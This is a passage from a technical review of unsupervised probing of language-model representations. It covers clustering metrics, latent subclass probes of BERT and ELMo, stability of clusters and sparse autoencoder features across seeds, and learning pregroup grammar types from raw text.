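Unlike the V-measure, B-cubed ranks the two mostly correct clusters above ten single-token clusters. But it scores the two clusters only slightly higher than one cluster containing every token, which gives no information. A B-cubed score therefore means little unless the score for that one large cluster is also reported.

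Van Heusden, Kamps and Marx (2024), in *Bcubed revisited*, point out another flaw. If an algorithm is given two items that belong together and separates them, its only decision is wrong, but the F1 is still 0.67 because each item gets credit for being in its own cluster. This mostly affects small groups, so it has little effect on common types such as persons.

### What each entropy term contributes

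Michael and colleagues tested the entropy terms on BERT. For named entities, the results were:

| Version | Yes-or-no accuracy | B-cubed F1 | Diversity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 0.96 | 0.41 | 2.85 | 1.45 |
| Even use of classes only | 0.96 | 0.27 | 4.78 | 31.23 |
| Clear membership only | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both terms | 0.88 | 0.48 | 7.00 | 1.10 |
| One big cluster | – | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
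| Supervised probe trained on the types | 0.94 | 0.87 | 8.58 | 1.88 |

Diversity is the effective number of classes, calculated as e raised to the entropy of the class sizes (using natural logarithms). Four equally large classes have a diversity of 4, and four unequal ones have less. The gold types have a diversity of 9.71. Uncertainty, which ranges from 1 to 32, is the number of classes a typical phrase is divided among.

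The probe spread nearly every phrase over all 32 classes with only the first term, and put everything in one class with only the second. Using both terms produced seven effective classes and the best agreement with the gold types, but errors on the yes-or-no task rose from 4% to 12%. For dependencies, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.86, while F1 rose only from 0.18 to 0.22.

The version with neither term may be the best evidence in the table. Nothing forced it to use several classes, and it had no entropy settings to tune, yet its F1 was 0.41, compared with 0.23 for a single cluster. The yes-or-no task alone made the probe separate some types of entity.

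### Persons, dates and numbers

The main experiments used both terms with α = β = 1.5. ELMo and BERT each reached an overall F1 of 0.50 on named entities, but they separated different types:

| Gold type | BERT F1 | ELMo F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

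A common type can score well even if all the entities are in one cluster, but this cannot explain the two highest figures. The precision of a single cluster is the sum of the squared shares of the types. Here it is 0.13, so no type can make up more than about 37% of the entities. A type that common would get an F1 of about 0.54 from a single cluster. ELMo's 0.81 for persons and BERT's 0.70 for dates are well above that, but BERT's 0.54 for organisations is less convincing.

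BERT grouped people with places and nationalities. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be because BERT splits many names into pieces. They attribute the very low scores for events, laws and languages to the world knowledge needed to recognise them. But these types are also rare, and a loss that rewards classes of equal size discourages small ones.

Both models sorted numbers differently from the annotators, who distinguish cardinals such as "three" from ordinals such as "third". The models' classes grouped small cardinals, up to about seven, with the ordinals and put larger cardinals elsewhere. The models might represent quantity, but the split could also come from spelling, since writers tend to spell out small numbers and use digits for large ones.

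To see which gold labels the classes mixed, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the probability that two phrases from the same class have labels a and b. Suppose persons and places each make up 20% of the entities. If the classes had nothing to do with these labels, p(a, b) would be 0.04 and the nPMI would be 0. If it were 0.08, the nPMI would be about 0.27, which means that the classes tend to put persons and places together. It is −1 if two labels never share a class. Splitting a label over several pure classes does not change the value, so nPMI shows which labels the probe confuses, while B-cubed recall shows how finely it divides them.

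For dependencies, the nPMI showed groups that a linguist would recognise. Subjects and objects tended to share classes, as did words that usually come before the noun they depend on, such as determiners and adjectives. Modifiers that follow the noun, such as relative clauses, formed another group. Some of this grouping may reflect word order, which the probe could use without representing what a subject or a modifier is.

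### Finer roles than PropBank's

The departure from human annotation was largest for semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. The gold labels followed PropBank, a scheme that numbers the main arguments of each verb. In "Anna gave Ben the book", "Anna" is ARG0, the giver, "the book" is ARG1, the thing given, and "Ben" is ARG2, the recipient. Modifiers of time, place and manner have their own labels.

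PropBank's labels had a diversity of 8.7 in these data, compared with 18.7 for the classes from BERT and 22.4 for those from ELMo. In BERT, ARG0 had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.17, and ARG1 had 0.50 and 0.09. Recall was low because the probe spread each role over many classes. Michael and colleagues find this plausible because PropBank's core roles mean different things for different verbs, and other theories divide them further. For example, a seller and a driver have different roles in FrameNet, but both would be ARG0 in PropBank.

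However, the low recall may be mostly a result of the number of classes. If there are about 19 classes of equal size, each holds about 5% of the phrases. A label that covers 30% of the phrases must then be spread over at least six classes, so its recall cannot be much above 0.17, whether or not it contains natural subtypes. The precision also counts against the idea that the classes are finer roles. On average, about half of the phrases in the same class as an ARG0 have some other label, so the classes mix PropBank's roles as well as dividing them. Comparing the classes with FrameNet's roles would have tested the idea directly, but Michael and colleagues left further comparisons of this kind to later work.

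### Can the method find structure that is not there?

Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity and low power, meaning that it rarely reports structure that is absent but often misses structure that is present. They are clearly right that it often misses structure. A supervised probe reached an F1 of 0.87 on the same BERT vectors, so the vectors contained most of the information about entity types. The method also found almost nothing in BERT's context-independent input vectors, although the ALBERT study described earlier found that such vectors separate people from places.

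The argument for high specificity is that the probe never sees the types, so it could hardly produce a class of persons unless the vectors already set persons apart. This is persuasive for persons and dates, but it depends on the probe's classes matching categories that people had already defined. It therefore doesn't support the finer semantic roles, which are interesting because they disagree with the annotation.

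In the coreference task, the probe had to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing. All the positive examples have the same gold label, but the probe divided them into 14 to 16 effective classes in every model that uses context. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find fine-grained structure even when the labels are binary. The division could equally be a product of the entropy term, which rewards using several classes whether or not the data contain distinct groups. Even if the examples vary continuously, the probe can still divide them, perhaps by sentence length or the distance between the two expressions. Low uncertainty about class membership does not rule this out, because large weights can assign even points near a boundary almost entirely to one class.

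The number of classes depends on the vectors and the task as well as the entropy term. With the same settings, BERT's input vectors gave only 1.6 effective classes for coreference, and contextual vectors gave only two to four on a relation-labelling task whose gold labels have a diversity of about 25. But the input vectors are a poor control, since on several tasks the probe using them did no better than guessing on the yes-or-no question. The same doubt applies to the results for constituents, where the probe using BERT was right only 61% of the time.

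Michael and colleagues also used gold labels to choose the strengths of the two entropy terms, comparing F1 scores for BERT on named entities and dependencies. Tuning two numbers can't teach a probe which phrases are dates, but it can select the level of detail that annotators prefer. This objection applies less to the class of persons found in ELMo, because the researchers didn't tune the settings on ELMo.

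For each result, they also trained five probes and kept the one that agreed most with the other four. This selection used no gold labels, but the published F1 scores come from the most typical run and don't show the spread between runs. The nPMI results are safer because they combine all five probes.

### Controls that would settle it

The most useful control would be to run the whole procedure on data with no subtypes, replacing the vectors of the positive examples with random points from a single normal distribution that has the same average and spread. Any classes the probe then found would come from the method, so only a clearly different result on the real vectors would be evidence of subtypes.

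An untrained model with the same architecture would show how much comes from the words and their order alone. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) used this control in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, a supervised study of semantic roles. They trained four small language models and tested whether a probe could find the phrase that answers a question such as "Who took a walk?" F1, here the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, was 36 to 45 out of 100 with the trained models and 24 to 26 with untrained ones. The untrained models therefore reached more than half of the trained models' score, although some of that came from input word vectors that the researchers let adapt to the task.

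Researchers could choose the entropy settings without gold types by taking the strongest ones that barely reduce yes-or-no accuracy. Michael and colleagues used a similar rule to choose the size of the hidden layer, taking the smallest that kept at least 97% of the best accuracy. The same rule would have excluded their entropy settings, because the resulting accuracy of 0.88 is only 92% of the best accuracy, 0.96.

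In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) tested a similar classifier on data whose finer categories were known. They merged ten kinds of picture into two groups of five and trained a network to tell the groups apart, with five unnamed subclasses for each group. The subclasses matched the original kinds for 39.3% of the pictures, and for 64.6% when an extra training term encouraged the network to use all the subclasses. Choosing at random within the correct group would give 20%. The extra term did not reduce accuracy on the two groups, perhaps because the whole network could adapt, whereas Michael and colleagues kept the language model fixed.

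This shows that a yes-or-no task can recover real subtypes, but the conditions were favourable. The subtypes were equally common, and the researchers gave the network the correct number of subclasses. It does not show what happens when there are no subtypes to find.

### Later work on argument structure

Later studies of verbs and their arguments have mostly replaced role labels with other human input. *The Case for Scalable, Data-Driven Theory* (Michael, 2023) describes a 2021 method by Michael and Luke Zettlemoyer that groups arguments by the questions they answer. In "Anna gave Ben the book", "the book" answers both "What is given?" and "What does something give?" A model trained on human-written questions estimates how likely each question is for each argument, and the method clusters arguments with similar questions.

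For "give", this produced clusters that were 98% ARG0, 98% ARG1 and 94% ARG2. Modifiers were mixed, as in latent subclass learning, and the most common label in one such cluster covered only 46% of it. The method did not split the core roles, but this does not contradict the finer roles found in BERT, because it clusters each verb separately and does not test whether a giver and a seller have the same role.

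In *FrameEOL*, Yano, Yamada and colleagues (2025) clustered verbs by the situation they describe, so losing a medal to a rival and losing it in a restaurant should belong in different clusters. They prompted the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to name the situation, then clustered the vectors from the end of the prompt. The B-cubed F1 was only 16.0 out of 100, compared with 42.8 for vectors from the much smaller BERT. Adding five labelled examples to Gemma's prompt raised its score to 58.6 without changing its parameters. As with the upper layers of multilingual BERT, the low clustering score did not mean that the information was missing. Clustering each verb's uses first and then merging across verbs also raised the score without examples from 16.0 to 45.4, so much of the failure came from the clustering procedure.

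In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) examined four sentence patterns, including the ditransitive ("She gave him a book") and the *way* construction ("He fought his way to the top"). They collected 800 sentences with search patterns and checked them by hand. A supervised probe identified the sentence pattern with over 90% accuracy from the second layer on. The clusters were most distinct at layer 4, but their separation score there was only −0.072, where 0 means no separation and −1 means perfect separation. The *way* construction stood out most, which is unsurprising because every example contains the word "way".

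Within the ditransitive, Liu and Wu saw smaller groups that seemed to separate verbs like "give" from verbs like "tell". These groups resemble the finer roles that Michael and colleagues reported. However, they appeared in plots made with t-SNE, a technique that draws high-dimensional points on a plane and can make continuous data look like separate clusters. Liu and Wu measured how well the four patterns separated, but not how well the groups within them did.

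## Whether the same categories return on a second run

If a method finds real categories in a model's vectors, it should find roughly the same ones when it is run with another seed or on another sample of text. Stability is the degree to which it does. Researchers can measure stability without gold labels, so they can use it even for a language that has no treebank.

SyntDEC's many-to-one accuracy varied by only about 1.5 points between runs, but this doesn't show that the same categories returned, because two runs can score equally well and still divide the nouns differently.

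### Comparing two runs

von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, a review of the theory, describes the usual procedure. A researcher makes several altered versions of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding a little noise to every point. The researcher then clusters each version and averages the differences between the results. Two subsamples contain different points, so the comparison either uses only the points they share or assigns every point to its nearest centre in each clustering. The size of the alterations matters. Tiny changes leave every clustering the same, and large ones destroy the structure that the researcher hoped to find.

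Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 1 in one run may correspond to cluster 2 in the next. One way to compare two runs is to try every pairing of their clusters and keep the one under which the fewest points change cluster. The share of points that still change cluster is the minimal matching distance. Another way is to compare the runs on pairs of points, which doesn't require matching the clusters. Two runs agree on a pair if both put the points in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the runs agree.

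Suppose two runs sort six words as follows:

| Run | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | dog, cat, love | eat, sleep, run |
| Second | love, eat, sleep, run | dog, cat |

Six words make 15 pairs:

| | Together in second run | Apart in second run |
|---|---|---|
| Together in first run | a = 4 | b = 2 |
| Apart in first run | c = 3 | d = 6 |

The runs agree on a + d = 10 pairs, so the Rand index is 10/15 ≈ 0.667. Only "love" has moved, so the matching distance is 1/6.

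Some of this agreement would arise by chance. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) removes it:

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two runs agree on which items belong in the same category, corrected for chance. Of the N pairs of items, a are grouped together in both runs, b only in the first, c only in the second, and d in neither. The Rand index, RI = (a + d) / N, is the fraction of pairs on which the runs agree. The adjusted index is ARI = (RI − E) / (1 − E), where E = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N² is the agreement expected by chance.

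RI is the Rand index, N is the number of pairs, and E is the average Rand index for random clusterings with the same cluster sizes. Here E = (6 × 7 + 9 × 8)/225 ≈ 0.507, so the ARI is 0.160/0.493 ≈ 0.32. Identical clusterings score 1, random ones score 0 on average, and clusterings that agree less than expected by chance score below 0.

Correcting the Rand index for chance matters most when there are many clusters. Two unrelated clusterings of a large text into 45 equal clusters have a Rand index of about 0.96, because both put nearly every pair of items in different clusters. Their adjusted Rand index (ARI) is about 0.

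An ARI has no simple meaning, however. Chacón (2019), in *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance*, notes that a value of 0.82 need not mean closer agreement than 0.73 for a different pair of clusterings, because the chance level may differ. In Chacón's example, an algorithm sorts 150 iris flowers into three species and misplaces three flowers, which gives an ARI of 0.94. The matching distance is 0.02, which means that 2% of the flowers would have to change cluster.

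Chance agreement can also mislead a researcher who uses stability to choose the number of clusters. Haslbeck and Wulff (2016), in *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability*, clustered 150 points drawn from three groups. Uncorrected instability had a low point at three clusters, but it started falling again at six and dropped below its value at three at around 23 to 25. With many small clusters, nearly all pairs of points fall in different clusters in both runs, whatever the data look like. When they divided the instability by its expected value for random clusters of the same sizes, three clusters was again the best choice.

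### When k-means is stable

For n points and centres c₁, …, c_k, the average squared distance that k-means tries to minimise is

Q = (1/n) Σ_i min_j ‖x_i − c_j‖².

The theory that von Luxburg reviews begins with an idealised version of k-means, which always finds the lowest possible Q. As samples grow, Q becomes nearly the same function for every sample. If a single set of centres is best for the population, every large sample gives centres close to it, and the instability shrinks to zero.

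If several sets of centres are equally good, which one is found depends on chance differences between samples, however large the samples are. For example, if three equal clusters lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, k-means with k = 2 has three equally good solutions, because it can merge any two of the clusters. Two samples then lead to the same solution only a third of the time.

With enough data, the stability of the idealised algorithm shows only whether the best solution is unique. Ties for the best solution mostly come from symmetry, and real data are rarely symmetrical, so the algorithm is stable for almost any k, including the wrong ones.

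In practice, k-means can get stuck in a solution that is not the best, and this makes its stability more informative. Suppose the data form two well-separated groups and k = 3. The starting positions determine which group gets two centres and which gets one. In the case that von Luxburg describes, each outcome occurs about half the time, so the results are unstable and the researcher can tell that three clusters are too many.

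This argument fails when k is too small, because the centres no longer stay in the groups where they started. Von Luxburg also expects the conclusions to hold for around ten clusters but not for around a hundred. It is unclear whether they would help someone choosing between 12 and 45 word classes.

### Stable with the wrong number of clusters

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a data set of three groups, two of which are closer to each other than to the third. With k = 2, k-means merges the two close groups in every reasonably large sample, so the result is perfectly stable even though the number of clusters is wrong.

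A similar example from von Luxburg shows that stability depends little on the number of groups. Three groups of equal size have their centres at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). The upper two are 10 apart and the left two are 14 apart, so merging the upper two gives a lower squared error, and k-means with k = 2 nearly always merges them. If the upper right group contains 60% of the points and the others 20% each, k-means sometimes merges the left two.

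Merging the upper two is still best in the second case, since it adds 15 to Q, whereas merging the left two adds 19.6. But the two increases are now closer, and the algorithm sometimes gets stuck in the worse solution. Two is the wrong number of clusters for both data sets, yet the results are stable only for the first.

Researchers usually run k-means from many starting positions and keep the solution with the lowest Q. Mourer and colleagues argue that this brings real k-means close to the idealised algorithm, so a stable but wrong answer is a risk in practice. They therefore also require that no cluster can be divided in a stable way. In their three-group example, the merged cluster splits into the same two parts each time, so the test rejects k = 2. They alter the data by adding noise instead of subsampling, because large subsamples would all give the same clusters.

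Clusters that follow word forms can return on a second run as reliably as clusters that follow word classes, so getting the same clusters again does not show that they are grammatical, even when the number of clusters is right.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The largest recent studies of stability concern sparse autoencoders. K-means puts each word in exactly one cluster, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes each vector as a sum of a few features from a long list called a dictionary. A word could then have one feature for being plural and another for belonging to a legal phrase. The method assumes that a model can represent more properties than its vectors have dimensions, because each property has its own direction and only a few are used at a time.

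For a representation h, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The list z has one number for each feature, and the function σ makes most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. If only features 17 and 402 are active, with strengths 3 and 1, ĥ is three times the direction of feature 17 plus the direction of feature 402, plus the constant b_dec. A sparse autoencoder typically expands each vector into tens of thousands of numbers, nearly all zero for any given word, whereas SyntDEC's autoencoder compressed each vector.

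Training starts from random weights, which depend on the seed, and adjusts them over hundreds of millions or billions of tokens. The original design minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ z_i,

where the second term penalises the use of many features. Its σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, for example 64. Neither uses labels. A person or a language model names each feature afterwards by reading passages in which it is active.

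### Matching features across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same vectors in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. Features have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match them between runs. They measured the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

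They did this once for the encoder vectors, which determine when a feature is active, and once for the decoder vectors, which determine what it adds. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, but two random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1, so chance matches are not a serious concern.

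Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M from different random seeds, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. They also compared nine seeds on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. This proportion fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

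These percentages depend on how the researchers built and trained the autoencoder. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, and longer training increased it. On GPT-2, autoencoders with the original ReLU design shared more features than TopK ones, and earlier studies with smaller ReLU dictionaries found more than 90% of features in common. The 30% figure for Llama 3 therefore reflects these choices as well as the model itself.

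Features that do not return can still be easy to interpret. One feature in Pythia was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it predicted fairly well where it would be active, scoring 0.865 out of 1. But the feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the first autoencoder would have had no reason to doubt this feature, while training only the second might have led them to conclude wrongly that Pythia did not represent the category. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the vectors rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

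### Which features return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature from one run as returning in another if the other run contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature returned in about 75% of the other 95 runs. About half of the features were stable, returning in at least 95% of those runs, and about a tenth were unstable, returning in at most 5%.

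The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's percentages, but the two studies are hard to compare. Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder vectors to match, and they used a smaller dictionary and a different model. Their matching rule also lets several features share a partner, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same results.

They also compared designs at similar numbers of active features per token:

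| Design | Active features | Variance explained (%) | Unstable (%) | Stable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 3.4 | 62.0 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation among the vectors that the autoencoder reproduces. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The ReLU design has almost no unstable features but reproduces the vectors less accurately. Since all four designs used the same GPT-2 layer, the differences in stability must come from the autoencoders.

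A more stable design is not necessarily better at finding the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four designs on artificial vectors whose true features they knew. Each vector was a weighted sum of about 20 out of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and some directions were much more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the directions. JumpReLU and the other two designs recovered only 7–9%, chiefly the most common ones, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. JumpReLU did worse than TopK even though its features were more stable on GPT-2. Artificial vectors may differ from GPT-2's in important ways, but the result is a reason not to use stability as a substitute for correctness.

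### What recurring subspaces rescue

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in GPT-2 mattered little individually. In separate tests, they removed stable features and then four times as many unstable ones from the autoencoder's output. The larger number more than made up for unstable features being active less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to both the reconstruction of the vectors and GPT-2's next-word predictions.

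The unstable features were also less relevant to grammar. A language model wrote descriptions of the features, and the researchers kept those that predicted reasonably well where a feature was active. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0% respectively. Many unstable features responded to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word, whereas stable ones more often concerned constructions or the role of a word in its sentence.

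Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features come from an arbitrary choice of axes. Any two axes that point in different directions within a plane are enough to describe every point in it. If GPT-2 uses a plane to represent a group of related properties, two autoencoders could find the same plane but learn different axes for it, so the plane would return on a second run without the individual features.

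Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane returned in only about 25% of runs, although the plane was similar from run to run. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce unstable features. They acknowledge that it does not show that the mechanism explains all the unstable features in GPT-2.

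In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also captured the unstable features of other runs well. The effective rank of these features, a measure of how many dimensions they spread over, was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80% for stable features. Some overlap between runs is therefore unsurprising, since even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture about 59% of the squared length of an average vector.

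The recurring subspaces are evidence that unstable features are not pure noise. But they don't justify naming an individual unstable feature and treating it as one of the model's categories, because another seed would give different features in the same subspace. Knowing the subspace also doesn't show which direction in it separates, say, subjects from objects. Finding that direction would normally require labelled examples, and so a supervised probe.

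A more practical remedy is to train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from different runs, removed duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialise a new autoencoder. After brief training, the new autoencoder explained about as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features.

### Readable features in random networks

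A readable feature may not reflect anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description of it. The language model then used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in other passages.

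In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Their scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector at the input. This suggests that the random models scored above chance because they still start from the same vector for every occurrence of a word, which lets an autoencoder find features that follow individual words. One feature from a random network was active on "small" and another on "papers". Such features are easy to describe for the same reason that clusters of a single word form are easy to name.

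Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones by measuring the entropy of the tokens that activated each feature. The entropy is zero for a feature that responds only to the token "papers" and higher for one that responds to many tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features had both high entropy and good descriptions. In the random models, it tended to stay low. Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average readability score as proof of learned features, but given these differences, they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

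Korznikov and colleagues instead trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder or the decoder vectors fixed at random values, or with the decoder vectors kept close to their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through the autoencoder's features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. Two autoencoders with fixed random decoder vectors and different seeds would have almost no features in common, so good scores on such tests do not imply that the same features would return on a second run.

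Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that decoder vectors stay near their starting points in ordinary training. This could explain why different seeds give different features, but it cannot explain why some features returned in nearly all of Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 runs, because random starting points are almost perpendicular to one another.

Stability distinguished trained from random networks better than readability did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the features could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. This is good evidence that the many stable features in the trained GPT-2 depend on what it learned, though they ran this control only with TopK autoencoders on one small model. ReLU autoencoders produce far more stable features on the trained GPT-2, but they would need the same control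 before their stability could count as evidence of learning. Even a feature that depends on training and returns with every seed may respond to a single word, so the entropy of its tokens is still worth checking.

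## Recovering grammatical and semantic types without type labels

Clustering can group "sleep" and "see" together as verbs, but it does not show that only "see" needs an object, which makes their types different. Raw text shows which words occur together, so an algorithm might be able to work out types from it without labels.

### How types cancel

In categorial grammar, every word has a type, and the types determine which strings of words are sentences. Some types are basic, such as S for a sentence and NP for a noun phrase. Others are functions, such as the type of "sleep", which takes a noun phrase on its left and yields a sentence.

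Pregroup grammar, a later form of categorial grammar, replaces functions with cancellation. Each basic type x has a right inverse xʳ and a left inverse xˡ, and two rules remove them:

x xʳ → 1 and xˡ x → 1.

"Cats" has the type NP and "sleep" has the type NPʳ S, so "cats sleep" reduces as follows:

NP (NPʳ S) → (NP NPʳ) S → S.

The verb's NPʳ cancels the noun phrase and leaves a sentence. "Sleep cats" gives NPʳ S NP, where nothing cancels, so it is not a sentence. A transitive verb such as "see" has the type NPʳ S NPˡ, so it takes a noun phrase on each side.

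*Pregroup Grammars and Chomsky's Earliest Examples* (Lambek, 2008) derives "ideas sleep" in the same way, using finer types that also record number and tense. A word can have several types in this grammar. For example, "green" has one type in "ideas are green" and another in "green ideas sleep".

### Learning types from a hundred sentences

In *A logical word embedding for learning grammar*, Deyo and Elser (2023) designed an algorithm that assigns such types to words using only raw text. Their work shows how much one can learn about types from unlabelled text when the cancellation rules are already known, though it does not probe a language model.

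The algorithm gives each word nine bits, in three groups of three. Each group belongs to one base type x, and its bits record whether xʳ, x and xˡ are present. If the groups stand for S, NP and N (noun), the codes look like this:

| Expression | Type | Code |
|---|---|---|
| cats | NP | 000 010 000 |
| sleep | NPʳ S | 010 100 000 |
| full stop | Sʳ | 100 000 000 |
| cats sleep | S | 010 000 000 |
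| cats sleep. | 1 | 000 000 000 |

The full stop cancels S, so a complete sentence comes to all zeros. Nothing tells the algorithm what the three groups stand for.

For every sentence, the algorithm has to find a tree that joins neighbouring words and phrases two at a time until only zeros remain. All occurrences of a word must have the same code, and every code except the full stop's must contain exactly one base type that is not inverted. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but meeting all of them at once is hard. The algorithm therefore lets the bits take any value, collects them in one long vector v, starts from random numbers and repeats the update

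v → (1 − β/2) v + (β/2) R_B(R_A(v)), with β = 0.5.

A is the set of vectors for which every step in every tree is valid and all occurrences of a word agree. B is the set for which every sentence ends in zeros, every code has one base type, and the steps of each tree fit together. R_A moves v to the nearest point of A and then the same distance beyond it, and R_B does the same for B. If v stops moving, the nearest point of A also lies in B and solves the problem. On real text v rarely stops moving, so Deyo and Elser take the vector from when v moved least and round its entries to 0 or 1.

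They first tried 100 artificial sentences, such as "they jump until a human sits", generated from their own small grammar. The solution they print assigns a separate code to pronouns, nouns, determiners, conjunctions and each of the two kinds of verb. Two of the base types act as noun phrase (NP) and sentence (S), but the third is the determiner instead of the noun, so a noun takes a determiner on its left and yields a noun phrase.

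The results were less neat for prepositions, which had three different codes. The code for "with" joins two noun phrases into a larger one. The code for "near" takes a noun phrase on the left and a whole sentence on the right, which would divide "all bears near a bear sit" into "all bears", "near" and "a bear sit". Other random starts gave different solutions.

With 100 sentences from published fiction, the three base types tended to go to the most common words: "I", "the" and "a", and "to". This left no separate type for sentences, so noun phrases and sentences shared the type of "I". The full stop cancelled that type, which made "I." as complete as "I was visiting a friend." Deyo and Elser note that this helps with fragments made up of a noun phrase and a full stop. Allowing a fourth or fifth base type reduced the overlap, so the limit of three was partly responsible for it.

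Some semanticists also question the division between sentences and noun phrases, for different reasons. Liefke and Werning (2018), in *Evidence for Single-Type Semantics*, defend a theory in which subordinate sentences and noun phrases that refer to things have the same semantic type. Liefke, in *A Single-Type Semantics for the PTQ⋆-Fragment*, uses one basic type for a fragment of English that the logician Richard Montague analysed with two. These theories concern meaning and give no reason to accept "I." as a sentence, but they make it harder to dismiss a shared type as simply a mistake.

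The results on real text are rough. A typical solution had about 80 categories, most containing only one or two rare words. With 1,000 sentences, the algorithm often failed to analyse several hundred. Deyo and Elser used no gold types, even for scoring. They judged the solutions mainly by reading sentences generated from them. This is a weak test because, when the algorithm had learned from only 100 sentences, 10–15% of those it generated were copied from the training text. They also selected the training text, favouring sentences with common words and discarding those with commas or fewer than four words.

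### Why text cannot settle the base types

The choice between nouns and determiners as a base type is a problem of identifiability. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters, apart from trivial alternatives. Here is a lexicon of five words with three sets of types:

| Word | Textbook | Renamed | Recoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| it | NP | A | NP |
| the | NP Nˡ | A Bˡ | D |
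| dog | N | B | Dʳ NP |
| sleeps | NPʳ S | Aʳ S | NPʳ S |
| sees | NPʳ S NPˡ | Aʳ S Aˡ | NPʳ S NPˡ |

"The dog sleeps" is a sentence under both the textbook types and the recoded types. The textbook types give NP (Nˡ N) NPʳ S and the recoded types give (D Dʳ) NP NPʳ S, both of which reduce to NP NPʳ S and then to S. "Dog the sleeps" does not reduce to S under either set of types.

The two grammars agree on every other string as well. In both, "the" can cancel only with a "dog" directly to its right, and the pair leaves NP. The remaining words have the same types in both columns. So no collection of sentences, however large, could show whether the noun or the determiner is basic. Frequencies would not help either, because both grammars can give every sentence the same probability. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) makes the general point that learning can aim only at the probabilities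 of sentences, since no learner can distinguish grammars that make identical predictions.

Renaming a grammar's hidden categories is harmless because it changes only their labels. Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012) note in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees* that a grammar with k hidden categories always has at least k! equivalent versions, one for each way of permuting the categories. They therefore count a model as identifiable if, except in rare cases, only finitely many parameter settings fit the data.

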